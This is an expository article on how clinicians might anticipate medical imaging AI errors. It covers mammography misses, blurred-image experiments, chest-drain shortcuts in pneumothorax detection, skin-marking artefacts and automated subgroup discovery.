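Comparisons of cancers missed by AI with those missed by radiologists leave out the cancers that both missed, which can be most of a model's misses. In Norway, another 1,812 women were diagnosed with cancer in the two years after a screening that had not found it. The model had put 625 of these cancers (34.5%) among the least suspicious 70% of exams, compared with 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Radiologists had therefore also missed 85% of the 732 cancers that the model scored this low.

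Kappa between the radiologists' and the model's errors on all 7,789 cancers works out at about 0.41, which is considerable overlap. But this would not help a radiologist much to anticipate the model's errors, because some of these cancers may not have been visible at screening. Their images would be intrinsically difficult but might look easy. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women whose cancers had been found between screenings. Although they knew the diagnosis, they judged that 41% of the images had been correctly read as negative.

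### Misses that change with the software

An accurate description of which cancers a model misses may no longer hold after the model is updated. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian mammograms, which included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If any score below the maximum of 10 counts as a miss, the old version missed 95 of these cancers and the new one missed 48. The new version caught 58 of the 95 but missed 11 that the old version had caught. At least three of those 11 had looked moderately suspicious or worse to both radiologists.

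Larsen and colleagues found "no obvious explanation" in the tumours' characteristics for why the new version gave higher scores, but detection did improve more for some types of cancer than others. The old version missed 15 of 96 asymmetries. The new one missed five, about the same rate as for spiculated masses. A radiologist who had learned to distrust the old version on asymmetries would now be checking them for little reason, because her "mental model" of the system, to use Bansal and colleagues' term, would be outdated.

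Different products also pick out different cancers. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026) examined mammograms taken years before screening found a cancer. Four of the 14 cancers selected only by one model showed calcifications alone, compared with none of the 18 selected only by the other. The difference is uncertain with so few cancers, but it is a reason not to assume that experience with one product applies to another.

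### Fractures in children with fragile bones

Clinicians sometimes have reason to expect errors because of the patient rather than the image. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial tool on 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. Repeated breaks and healing can make these children's bones look unusual. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging examined the same 336 images. Two senior paediatric radiologists, who also had access to earlier X-rays, set the reference standard.

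In 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the tool, and they were right in 76 of them. The tool had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and marked one that did not exist in the other 24. These figures overstate an individual radiologist's advantage over the tool, because five radiologists who agree are usually more reliable than one. On average, a radiologist working alone missed 41 of the 206 fractures, while the tool missed 80.

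The developers had not specifically trained the tool on patients with fragile bones, and a clinician who knew this would have had good reason to expect it to perform poorly on them. But the details of the training data are not public. The vendor told the researchers privately that 8.2% of the data came from children aged 12 or under and 13% from people aged 13 to 25. The vendor markets the tool for children and adults, with no lower age limit.

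In an earlier study of 478 children aged 6 to 13, the tool's sensitivity was 93.6% and its specificity 84.6%, about as good as in adults. A clinician might have wrongly inferred from the percentages above that it would do badly on all children. Among the children with osteogenesis imperfecta, its sensitivity per examination was 86.2% and its specificity 57.1%. Pauling and colleagues attribute the drop to the condition, but they had no comparison group of other children. Four-fifths of the fractures were already healing, which may also have made them harder for the tool to detect.

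Knowing about the training data would not have told the clinician which X-rays the tool would get wrong, or whether to expect missed fractures or false alarms. It also would not have been a good reason to switch the tool off. When the radiologists read the images again with the tool's output, their average accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, mostly because they reported fewer nonexistent fractures. Some of this gain could be due to practice, because nobody read the images twice without the tool. However, when radiologists withdrew a suspected fracture in agreement with the tool, they were wrong 46% of the time.

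### Which traits a clinician can use in advance

Osteogenesis imperfecta is usually in a child's medical record before anyone takes the X-ray, so a clinician can plan for it. A radiologist can't measure a breast tumour until she has found it. Knowing that a model tends to miss small tumours may then help her disregard a low score, but she is recognising an error rather than anticipating one. The same is true of asymmetries and distortions, and she can't learn the tumour type without a biopsy.

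Radiologists can see breast density on a mammogram before anyone has found a tumour, but double-checking the model only in dense breasts would have covered none of the eight AI-missed cancers in Sossavi's study and five of the 15 in van Winkel's. The Korean findings on location are more practical, because a radiologist can check the fat behind the gland and the area under the nipple in every patient. She would then know where to look, but not which mammograms the model will get wrong.

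No visible trait in these studies distinguishes AI-missed cancers well enough to predict individual errors. The most consistent trait is calcification, but models tend to find cancers that have it. At the lenient threshold, the Norwegian model missed only three of 889 invasive cancers with calcifications, and neither version of Transpara missed more than two of 104. The absence of calcifications is much less informative, because about four-fifths of the invasive cancers in Hovda's table had none and the model missed only 2% of those.

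## Blurred mammograms and the image features that networks and radiologists use

A radiologist and a neural network can miss the same number of cancers but not the same ones, because they may rely on different features of the image. Suppose the radiologist judges a mass by its outline and the network by the texture of the surrounding tissue. Each might find 80 of 100 cancers, but the radiologist would tend to miss cancers with harmless-looking outlines, while the network would tend to miss those in ordinary-looking tissue. They would both miss a cancer only when both features were misleading in the same image.

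*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Imagen, an image generator that researchers have also used as a classifier. On a set of distorted everyday photographs, Imagen was right 71% of the time and people 72%, but Imagen's errors overlapped less with a person's (kappa 0.31) than two people's errors did with each other (kappa 0.43).

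Researchers can test which features a radiologist or network relies on by removing one kind of information from an image and seeing whether the answers change. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) did this by blurring mammograms. For one group of breast lesions, blurring affected the networks but hardly the radiologists.

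### What blurring removes

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spacing and direction. Widely spaced stripes (low spatial frequencies) carry the broad shading, and closely spaced stripes (high spatial frequencies) carry edges, thin lines and specks. A low-pass filter weakens the closely spaced stripes and leaves the widely spaced ones almost unchanged. Reversing the transform then gives a blurred image.

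Makino and colleagues multiplied the strength of each pattern by

M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is the pattern's frequency and D₀ is a cutoff that sets the severity of the blur. A pattern at the cutoff keeps 61% of its strength. If the cutoff corresponds to stripes 1 mm apart on the breast, stripes 2 mm apart keep 88% of their strength and stripes 0.5 mm apart keep 14%. The researchers used eight levels of blur, with cutoffs from 0.17 mm to 4 mm, as well as the original images.

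Blur can hide microcalcifications, which appear as white specks so small that radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. It also softens the borders of masses and asymmetries and the thin lines that radiate from a distortion. Makino and colleagues grouped masses, asymmetries and distortions as soft tissue lesions because they are more spread out than microcalcifications and radiologists have to look at more of the image to diagnose them.

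### How radiologists and networks read the blurred images

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and decided whether each breast had cancer. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign lesion and the rest had never needed a biopsy. Each radiologist read each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because they might remember an exam they had already seen.

The networks could process every exam at all nine levels. The researchers tested two designs. One zooms in on parts of a single image, and the other processes several views of the breasts together without zooming. They trained five networks of each design from different starting weights.

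Each radiologist had seen only a ninth of the possible combinations of exam and blur, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of blur from other influences. It estimates the probability p that a reader will call a case malignant:

p = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

b is the general tendency to call that type of lesion malignant, μ is how suspicious the particular case looks, ν is the individual reader's tendency with that type of lesion, and γ is the effect of the blur. The logistic function σ turns the sum of these terms into a probability. If b, μ and ν sum to 1, the reader has a 73% chance of calling the unblurred case malignant, and a blur effect of −1 lowers this to 50%.

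γ shows whether blur makes readers less suspicious, but not whether it makes them less accurate. To assess accuracy, the researchers generated predictions from the fitted model and compared their distribution for cancers with their distribution for other cases. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers compared each group of readers only with its own results on unblurred images, because the radiologists and networks had worked under different conditions.

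### Different effects on soft tissue lesions and microcalcifications

For soft tissue lesions, blur caused both network designs to predict lower probabilities of cancer and to distinguish cancers from other cases less well, but it had almost no effect on the radiologists. Makino and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored.

For microcalcifications, blur reduced the performance of both radiologists and networks. The radiologists' performance fell steadily under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks' held steady under mild blur and fell under severe blur. Makino and colleagues could not conclude whether the two use different features here, because both are sensitive to the loss of fine detail.

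The networks might have done badly on blurred images only because their training had included none, so the researchers trained new networks on blurred images. On soft tissue lesions, these distinguished cancers about as well as networks trained and tested on the original images. Networks evidently use the fine detail in these lesions when it is available but can learn to do without it. On microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, which suggests that blur removes information the networks need.

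Seven radiologists marked up to three small regions that they found most suspicious in each image from 120 of the exams. To locate the fine detail that the networks used, the researchers then blurred only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, or all of it. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the rest of the image harmed the networks about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the marked regions did much less harm. Much of the detail that the networks used was therefore outside the marked regions.

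Some of this difference could arise because the marked regions were small and the rest of the image contained more detail to lose. But size can't explain all of it, because for microcalcifications, mild blur within the marked regions did about as much harm as mild blur across the whole image.

A mammogram can blur if the patient moves or the compression paddle relaxes. A radiologist may still see a mass clearly in a blurred image when the blur has lowered the probability of cancer that a network assigns to it. She could treat blur as a warning, but radiologists don't always agree about which images are blurred. *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* cites an experiment with simulated motion blur in which the average kappa between readers was only 0.26. She would also need to know whether the developer had trained the network on blurred images, since a network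 trained that way might need no extra checking.

### How pooling lesion types hides the difference

Makino and colleagues would have missed their main result if they had analysed all lesions together. An invented example with 20 cancers, ten of each type, shows how this can happen.

| Cancers found | Radiologist, original | Radiologist, blurred | Network, original | Network, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
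| Microcalcifications (10) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Soft tissue lesions (10) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| All (20) | 17 | 11 | 17 | 11 |

Blur makes the radiologist and the network each miss six more cancers, but all the radiologist's extra misses are microcalcifications, while half of the network's are soft tissue lesions. The totals don't show this difference. Likewise, when Makino and colleagues pooled the two types in their own data, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur.

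They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The best-known examples compare groups with different proportions of each subgroup. Here the radiologist and the network read the same cases, so their totals can match only if the differences between them run in opposite directions in the two subgroups. In the example, the network loses more soft tissue lesions than the radiologist but fewer microcalcifications. The real results under mild blur fit this pattern, because the radiologists got worse at microcalcifications while the networks did not.

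### Whether the extra detail is misleading

In an earlier preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the detail that networks used in soft tissue lesions "clearly spurious". The published paper makes a weaker claim, which the evidence supports better. Sensitivity to blur shows only that a network uses fine detail, and that detail could be a real sign of cancer that radiologists overlook.

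There is some evidence that fine detail contains such signs. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asked how likely the woman was to have or develop cancer. Some of the women had no visible lesion yet, but their cancers appeared within the next three years. Two of the four filters that removed coarse information made radiologists significantly better at identifying these women. The result is tentative because the two helpful filters were not the two mildest and only 13 to 21 radiologists saw images from each filter.

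Raat and Evans also describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists judged mammograms at a glance. The researchers scored them using d′, which measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of image and is 0 for guessing. The score fell from 1.06 to 0.26 when the researchers removed fine detail, but only to 0.96 when they removed coarse information. Radiologists therefore use fine detail for a first impression, even though Makino's radiologists, who had no half-second limit, hardly needed it for soft tissue lesions.

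Signs of cancer can also appear far from the tumour. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* cites reports that radiologists can sense an abnormality at a glance even from the healthy breast opposite a cancer. The detail outside the marked regions in Makino's study might be such a sign.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied five collections of medical images and found that patterns people can't interpret can be informative but unreliable. They made tiny changes to each training image that caused a network to give a different, randomly chosen diagnosis. They then labelled each altered image with that wrong diagnosis and trained a second network on these images. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but mislabelled. The second network could learn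 only from the subtle patterns that had misled the first, because only those patterns matched the new labels.

The second network had a balanced accuracy of 59% on ordinary images of tissue samples, compared with 11% for guessing, so the patterns must carry real information about the diagnosis. A network trained to ignore such patterns scored 76%, while one that could use everything scored 89%. But when the researchers altered the test images with blur, noise and other distortions, the network that ignored the patterns scored 46% and the one that could use everything scored 25%. Mouton and colleagues used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the patterns they studied are not the same as the fine detail in a mammogram. Still, their results show that a feature can improve a network's accuracy and also make it fail on images that look nearly the same to a doctor.

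Another limit of Makino's study is that it included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which gives about 33 readings by radiologists at each level of blur. A detection rate based on 33 readings has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points. The statistical model reduces this uncertainty by using data from all levels, but the study could still have missed a moderate effect of blur on radiologists.

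The model also uses the same blur effect for malignant and benign lesions of a given type. If blur made radiologists less suspicious of cancers but more suspicious of benign lesions, the two changes could cancel out. Benign soft tissue lesions outnumbered malignant ones by more than three to one, so they probably influenced the estimate strongly. Both network designs came from the researchers' own group, so commercial products may behave differently.

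### Results from newer networks

Makino and colleagues suggested that networks might be sensitive to blur because they tend to rely on texture rather than shape. That idea comes from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and others that used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) questions the score used in such experiments, because removing texture from the background raises the score even when the shapes stay the same.

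In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by removing texture or shape from everyday photographs, rather than setting one against the other. They either smoothed away the texture or cut each photograph into 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and several networks kept on the altered photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP learned from images paired with text.

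| | Texture smoothed | Squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 65% |
| CLIP | 95% | 76% |

The older network relied far more on the shapes of parts than on texture, so a general preference for texture probably doesn't explain Makino's result. But all these networks lost more accuracy than people did when texture was removed, which fits Makino's finding that networks rely more on fine detail. The gap was much smaller for the newer networks.

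Smoothing moderately reduced a network's accuracy on images of tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on its accuracy on retinal photographs and images of skin. Burgert and colleagues didn't test clinicians on these images.

Wolff and colleagues provide more direct evidence that fine detail makes networks' errors differ from people's. They showed blurred photographs to a recent version of CLIP and compared its errors with those of people who had seen the originals. Blurring raised the agreement between their errors (kappa) from 0.28 to 0.37, more than halfway to the 0.43 between two people. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Having the same accuracy can itself raise kappa, but that is probably not the only reason for the increase, because Imagen also matched people's accuracy and its kappa was only 0.31.

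These people saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, and human vision picks up less fine detail in that short a time. Blurring might therefore do less to make a network's errors resemble those of a radiologist who can study an image and zoom in.

Wolff and colleagues also argue that a model can become more accurate than people only by using features that people do not use. If so, as models improve, doctors may find it harder to anticipate a model's errors from the errors they make themselves. On the benchmark Wolff and colleagues used, the highest possible kappa between a model and people approaches 0 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes almost no errors can share very few with people.

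The newest networks vary in how they respond to blur. CLIP is a vision transformer, a design that compares all parts of an image with one another. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites an argument that such networks weaken high frequencies layer by layer, yet Wolff's results suggest that CLIP still uses detail that people do not. In pathology, *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology* reports that blur reduced the performance of all three designs tested on breast tissue.

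Some multimodal models for pathology, by contrast, remained fairly accurate on blurred images in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), but this doesn't mean that they read images as pathologists do. One of them, Patho-R1, answered 47.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the image was blank, so it must have relied partly on the wording of the questions and answers. A model can be insensitive to blur because it uses coarse shapes, as radiologists may do, or because it makes little use of the image.

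These newer experiments suggest that the gap Makino found depends on the network's training and the type of image. None of them had radiologists and networks read the same blurred mammograms, and they do not show how large the gap is for current mammography products.

### Human reading errors and their counterparts in networks

Radiologists also miss abnormalities that are plainly visible. Harvard Medicine's *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* reports that radiology error rates are around 4% for all images and up to 30% for abnormal ones, and have changed little since the 1940s. Some of the causes have no close counterpart in a network whose weights are fixed after training.

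One cause is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on another task. In one experiment, radiologists counted nodules in CT scans of the lungs, and 83% of them missed a gorilla that the researchers had inserted into the last set. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of the nodules, and eye tracking showed that radiologists had looked at it without noticing it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a fingerprint, perhaps because they had learned to filter out irrelevant information.

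A network that scores lung nodules would also fail to report the gorilla, but because it has no output for anything except nodules, however large or obvious. A clinician can anticipate this failure if she knows which findings the network covers. Networks that zoom in on selected regions can fail in a way that is closer to human inattention, since they may never process the other regions in detail.

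Radiologists are also less likely to notice further abnormalities once they have found one, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Dayanandan and Lall (2025), in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, mention a patient with tuberculosis who died of an undiagnosed lymphoma. They cite an estimate that 42% of errors in clinical imaging are "under-readings", a broader category that includes such cases.

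A network that scores each finding separately still scores the others after detecting one. But one abnormality may influence the score for another if the two often occurred together in the training images. Multimodal models that write reports one word at a time are a less clear case, because the words already written affect those that follow.

A radiologist's fatigue has no direct counterpart in a neural network. Harvard Medicine cites a study which found that radiologists would have to interpret an image every three to four seconds to keep up with their workload. A network with fixed weights and settings applies the same calculation to the last scan of a night shift as to the first. Its accuracy can still decline over months if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients, but a radiologist can't predict this from how tired she would be.

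A radiologist may overlook a rare disease because she seldom sees it and does not expect it. A network may have learned the disease poorly if its training data contained few examples, but a fixed network's score for an image doesn't depend on how many healthy patients came before.

A network's alarms are also less reliable when a disease is rare, even if the network's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, the network will flag 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, so half of its alarms will be correct. If only ten patients have the disease, it will flag nine sick patients and 99 healthy ones, so only one alarm in 12 will be correct. A clinician who knows how common the disease is among her patients can anticipate this without knowing which features the network uses.

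## Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The standard example of a model-specific hard case is a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a drain, a tube that lets out the air around the lung. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained to detect pneumothorax did much better on patients with a drain than on patients without one.

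### How a network learns to detect the drain

Hospital archives contain many X-rays of patients whose treatment has already begun. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 4,758 chest X-rays from a public collection, half of which showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A chest drain was visible in 74% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 11% of the others. A program that only looked for a drain would have classified 81% of these images correctly.

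The label on each training image typically records only whether there is a pneumothorax, not where it is or whether the patient has a drain. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error. A drain is long and has sharp edges, so a network can easily learn to detect it, while the edge of a collapsed lung may be only a faint line. The network can classify most of the diseased images correctly by raising its score whenever there is a drain. Those images then add little to the average error and have little further influence on the weights, even if they also show the faint line. The network has to learn the line mainly from the minority of diseased images without a drain.

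An invented example shows how a network that relies on a shortcut can score better on average. Two networks are tested on 1,000 collapsed lungs and produce equally many false alarms on other patients. Network A relies on chest drains, and network B relies on the appearance of the lung.

| Collapsed lungs detected | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (800) | 760 (95%) | 680 (85%) |
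| Without a drain (200) | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 860 (86%) | 840 (84%) |

Network A has the better average, but it misses 100 of the 200 patients without a drain, while network B misses 40. The smaller the subgroup, the less it affects the average. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had no drain, network A could miss all 50 and still detect 90% of the collapsed lungs.

### The gap that Oakden-Rayner found

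A hidden subgroup is an unlabelled group of cases within one diagnosis on which a model does much worse than its average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for hidden subgroups in several image collections, including ChestX-ray14. This collection contains 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They used an existing network trained on ChestX-ray14, and a radiologist recorded which pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) in the test set had a chest drain.

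| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 99% | 85% | 94% |

Even at a threshold so low that it flagged half of the patients without a pneumothorax, the network missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

The paper reports that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, but a share of about 60% fits its overall figures better. If the network had to distinguish pneumothoraces with and without drains from the same set of other X-rays, a share of 80% would give an overall AUC of about 0.91. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 63% of the pneumothoraces in the collection's official test set.

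Untreated cases matter most because they can be fatal. Patients with a chest drain already have a diagnosis, so detecting their pneumothorax again doesn't help. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model based on its overall result even though it does badly on the patients who need it.

The gap does not prove that the network relied on drains. Some of it may arise because small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too. A fairer test would compare pneumothoraces of similar size.

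### Whether foundation models still use the drain

Li and colleagues made such a comparison with eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. Six were trained on medical images and two on general ones. The researchers first kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a final layer to detect pneumothorax. The best model, Ark+, reached an AUC of 0.964.

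Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, two of the models detected 96% and 97% of those with a chest tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing when there was no tube. Adjusting all the weights helped somewhat, but MedImageInsight still detected only 72% of the small pneumothoraces without a tube, and Ark+ detected 59%.

Size can't explain much of this difference, because all of these pneumothoraces were small. Those with a tube didn't seem easier to see either. The tube helped the models give the right diagnosis, but it didn't help them find the pneumothorax. When the researchers trained networks to outline it, even the best did poorly in both groups, with an overlap score of 0.31 without a tube and 0.25 with one, where 1 would be a perfect outline.

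This shows that extensive earlier training on medical images does not prevent a model from picking up the shortcut. The foundation models may have learned it only when Li and colleagues adapted them, using X-rays in which tubes and pneumothorax went together.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in another model, MedCLIP, with an AUC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. However, they appear to have calculated the first AUC using only X-rays with drains, both with and without a pneumothorax. A model can't use the presence of a drain to tell these apart, so it could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap in this test.

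The drain labels were also unreliable. For X-rays without a pneumothorax, the researchers used a program that labelled 46% of them as having a drain, compared with 11% in Li's data. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images that the program had labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three.

### Three ways to find hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three methods: experts list subgroups in advance, a reviewer looks for patterns in a model's errors, or an algorithm sorts the cases into clusters.

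Listing subgroups in advance requires experts to choose them and label every test case. The researchers tried this with a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures, and a clinician might well have expected that drop.

Rarity is a less reliable guide to where a model will fail. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, metal implants were much rarer than degenerative joint disease (11% against 43%), yet a network's AUC was 0.98 for implants and only 0.76 for degenerative disease. Metal is much easier to see on an X-ray than degeneration. The training labels were also poorer for degeneration, since radiologists had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

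A list misses any subgroup the experts do not think of, and new treatments can make it outdated. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), standard practice is to compare groups by recorded traits such as age and sex, which would not have revealed the problem with drains.

Even an expert who anticipates a problem with drains needs drain labels, which many X-ray collections lack. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network to label drains and discarded the X-rays on which it was uncertain, but the network's AUC was only 0.84 on a test set of 60 images. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) did better, with a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 97.1%, although nobody manually checked the labels it gave to further collections.

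Any radiologist knows that drains and pneumothorax go together, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem with drains by auditing errors rather than by predicting it. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Such an audit requires cases with known diagnoses and a reviewer who can recognise what the errors have in common. It can miss a rare subgroup, because few cases from that subgroup will appear among the errors.

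Clustering does not require a list of subgroups. A network computes a set of numbers for each image just before its final score, and images with similar numbers tend to share features that the network has learned. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treated these numbers as coordinates and grouped the images with k-means. This algorithm places a few centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its images, and repeats the last two steps. They then looked for clusters with very different error rates.

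For pneumothorax, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone inspecting the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where the two clusters had similar rates of implants (29% and 26%) and degenerative disease (12% and 8%). Clustering works only if the network's internal numbers separate the subgroup from other cases, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster share.

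### Which shortcuts a clinician can foresee

Clinicians can anticipate some failures by listing subgroups in advance, because they know what staff do once they suspect a disease and which of those actions are visible in the image. This knowledge also lets them predict the direction of the errors. A network that relies on drains will tend to miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has no drain, and to raise a false alarm if the drain is still in place after the lung has recovered. Some clinicians have built test sets from such predictions.

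But a clinician who knows about a shortcut does not know whether a particular product relies on it. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model on 2,557 chest X-ray studies labelled by three thoracic radiologists. The model's AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981. The researchers, who included Oakden-Rayner, set 0.05 as the smallest difference in AUC that would matter clinically, and found that the model did not do meaningfully worse in any subgroup they examined, including those defined by drains. A radiologist who distrusted this model on patients without drains would have been relying on a finding about a different network.

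Even when a product does rely on drains, the warning applies to most people who need a first diagnosis, because they have no drain. A radiologist would have to distrust the model's negative results for nearly all of them.

Other shortcuts rely on features she could not see. Different X-ray machines produce slightly different noise, and a network may detect it, just as networks use fine detail in mammograms that radiologists ignore. If one machine examines more of the sick patients, the noise becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues used a Spanish collection in which machines from two manufacturers had each produced about half of the images, but 344 of the 383 pneumothoraces came from one manufacturer's machines.

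Classifiers trained on this collection showed a pattern in their early layers that resembled the effect of artificial noise in an earlier experiment. This would fit a shortcut based on the scanner, but the researchers could not confirm one. The images from the other machine also had a letter "R" in the corner, and only four of its test images showed a pneumothorax. A clinician would not notice the noise, but someone with access to the training data could find the imbalance by counting diagnoses for each machine.

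### Skin markings read as melanoma

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink, which can then appear in the photograph that a model analyses. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) studied how violet ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images that each showed 130 moles or melanomas. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the markings raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged more harmless moles as melanomas and its specificity fell significantly.

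A plausible explanation is that doctors had marked suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones in the training images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises a similar concern about its own data, which included photographs with markings. All the lesions in that study needed removal, but doctors might still have outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. The researchers used knowledge of clinical routine to anticipate this possible shortcut, and listing subgroups in advance requires the same kind of reasoning.

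Like ink, scale bars can mislead a network. These are small rulers that some cameras or programs superimpose on skin images. When Winkler, Sies and Fink tested them, sensitivity hardly changed, but with four of the scale bars specificity fell to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma.

Clinicians can do more about these shortcuts than about a missing drain. A dermatologist who knows about the problem can photograph the mole before marking it and leave out the scale bar. This removes the cause of the error, so she doesn't have to predict which moles the network will get wrong.

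### Programs that search for weak subgroups

Later methods of automatic subgroup discovery build on clustering. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step program that also tries to describe each group in words.

First, a separate network converts each image into a point in a space. Because it was trained on images paired with text, it can also convert phrases into points in the same space, and an image of a chest drain should lie near the phrase "chest drain".

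Domino then sorts the points into groups, taking into account the true diagnosis and the model's answer as well as the position of the image. The fit between an image and group j depends on the product

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the image's position, y its true diagnosis and ŷ the model's diagnosis. P(j) is the overall share of images in the group, and the other terms are the probabilities of finding that position, true diagnosis and model's diagnosis within it. The algorithm adjusts the groups until they fit all the images as well as possible. A larger γ gives more weight to the two diagnoses, which favours groups of similar errors, while a smaller γ favours groups of similar images. Collapsed lungs without drains that the model calls healthy could form one such group.

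To describe a group, Domino takes the average position of its images and subtracts the average position of all images with the same diagnosis. The result represents how the group differs from other cases of the disease. Domino then compares this result with thousands of phrases and selects the closest match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems, each with a known weak subgroup, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase described the subgroup correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the weakness.

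Its clustering was less useful for finding shortcuts. On everyday photographs, sorting the images by their true and predicted classes worked better for this kind of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that such a tool could give users a false sense of security, because it may miss important subgroups on which a model fails.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions from the clusters

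A cluster of images helps a person anticipate errors only if she can correctly identify the kind of case the model fails on. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a network that detected objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where the network did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors.

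The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
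| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The result for random errors also suggests that an auditor who reviews a small sample of errors may well see a pattern that does not hold for other cases.

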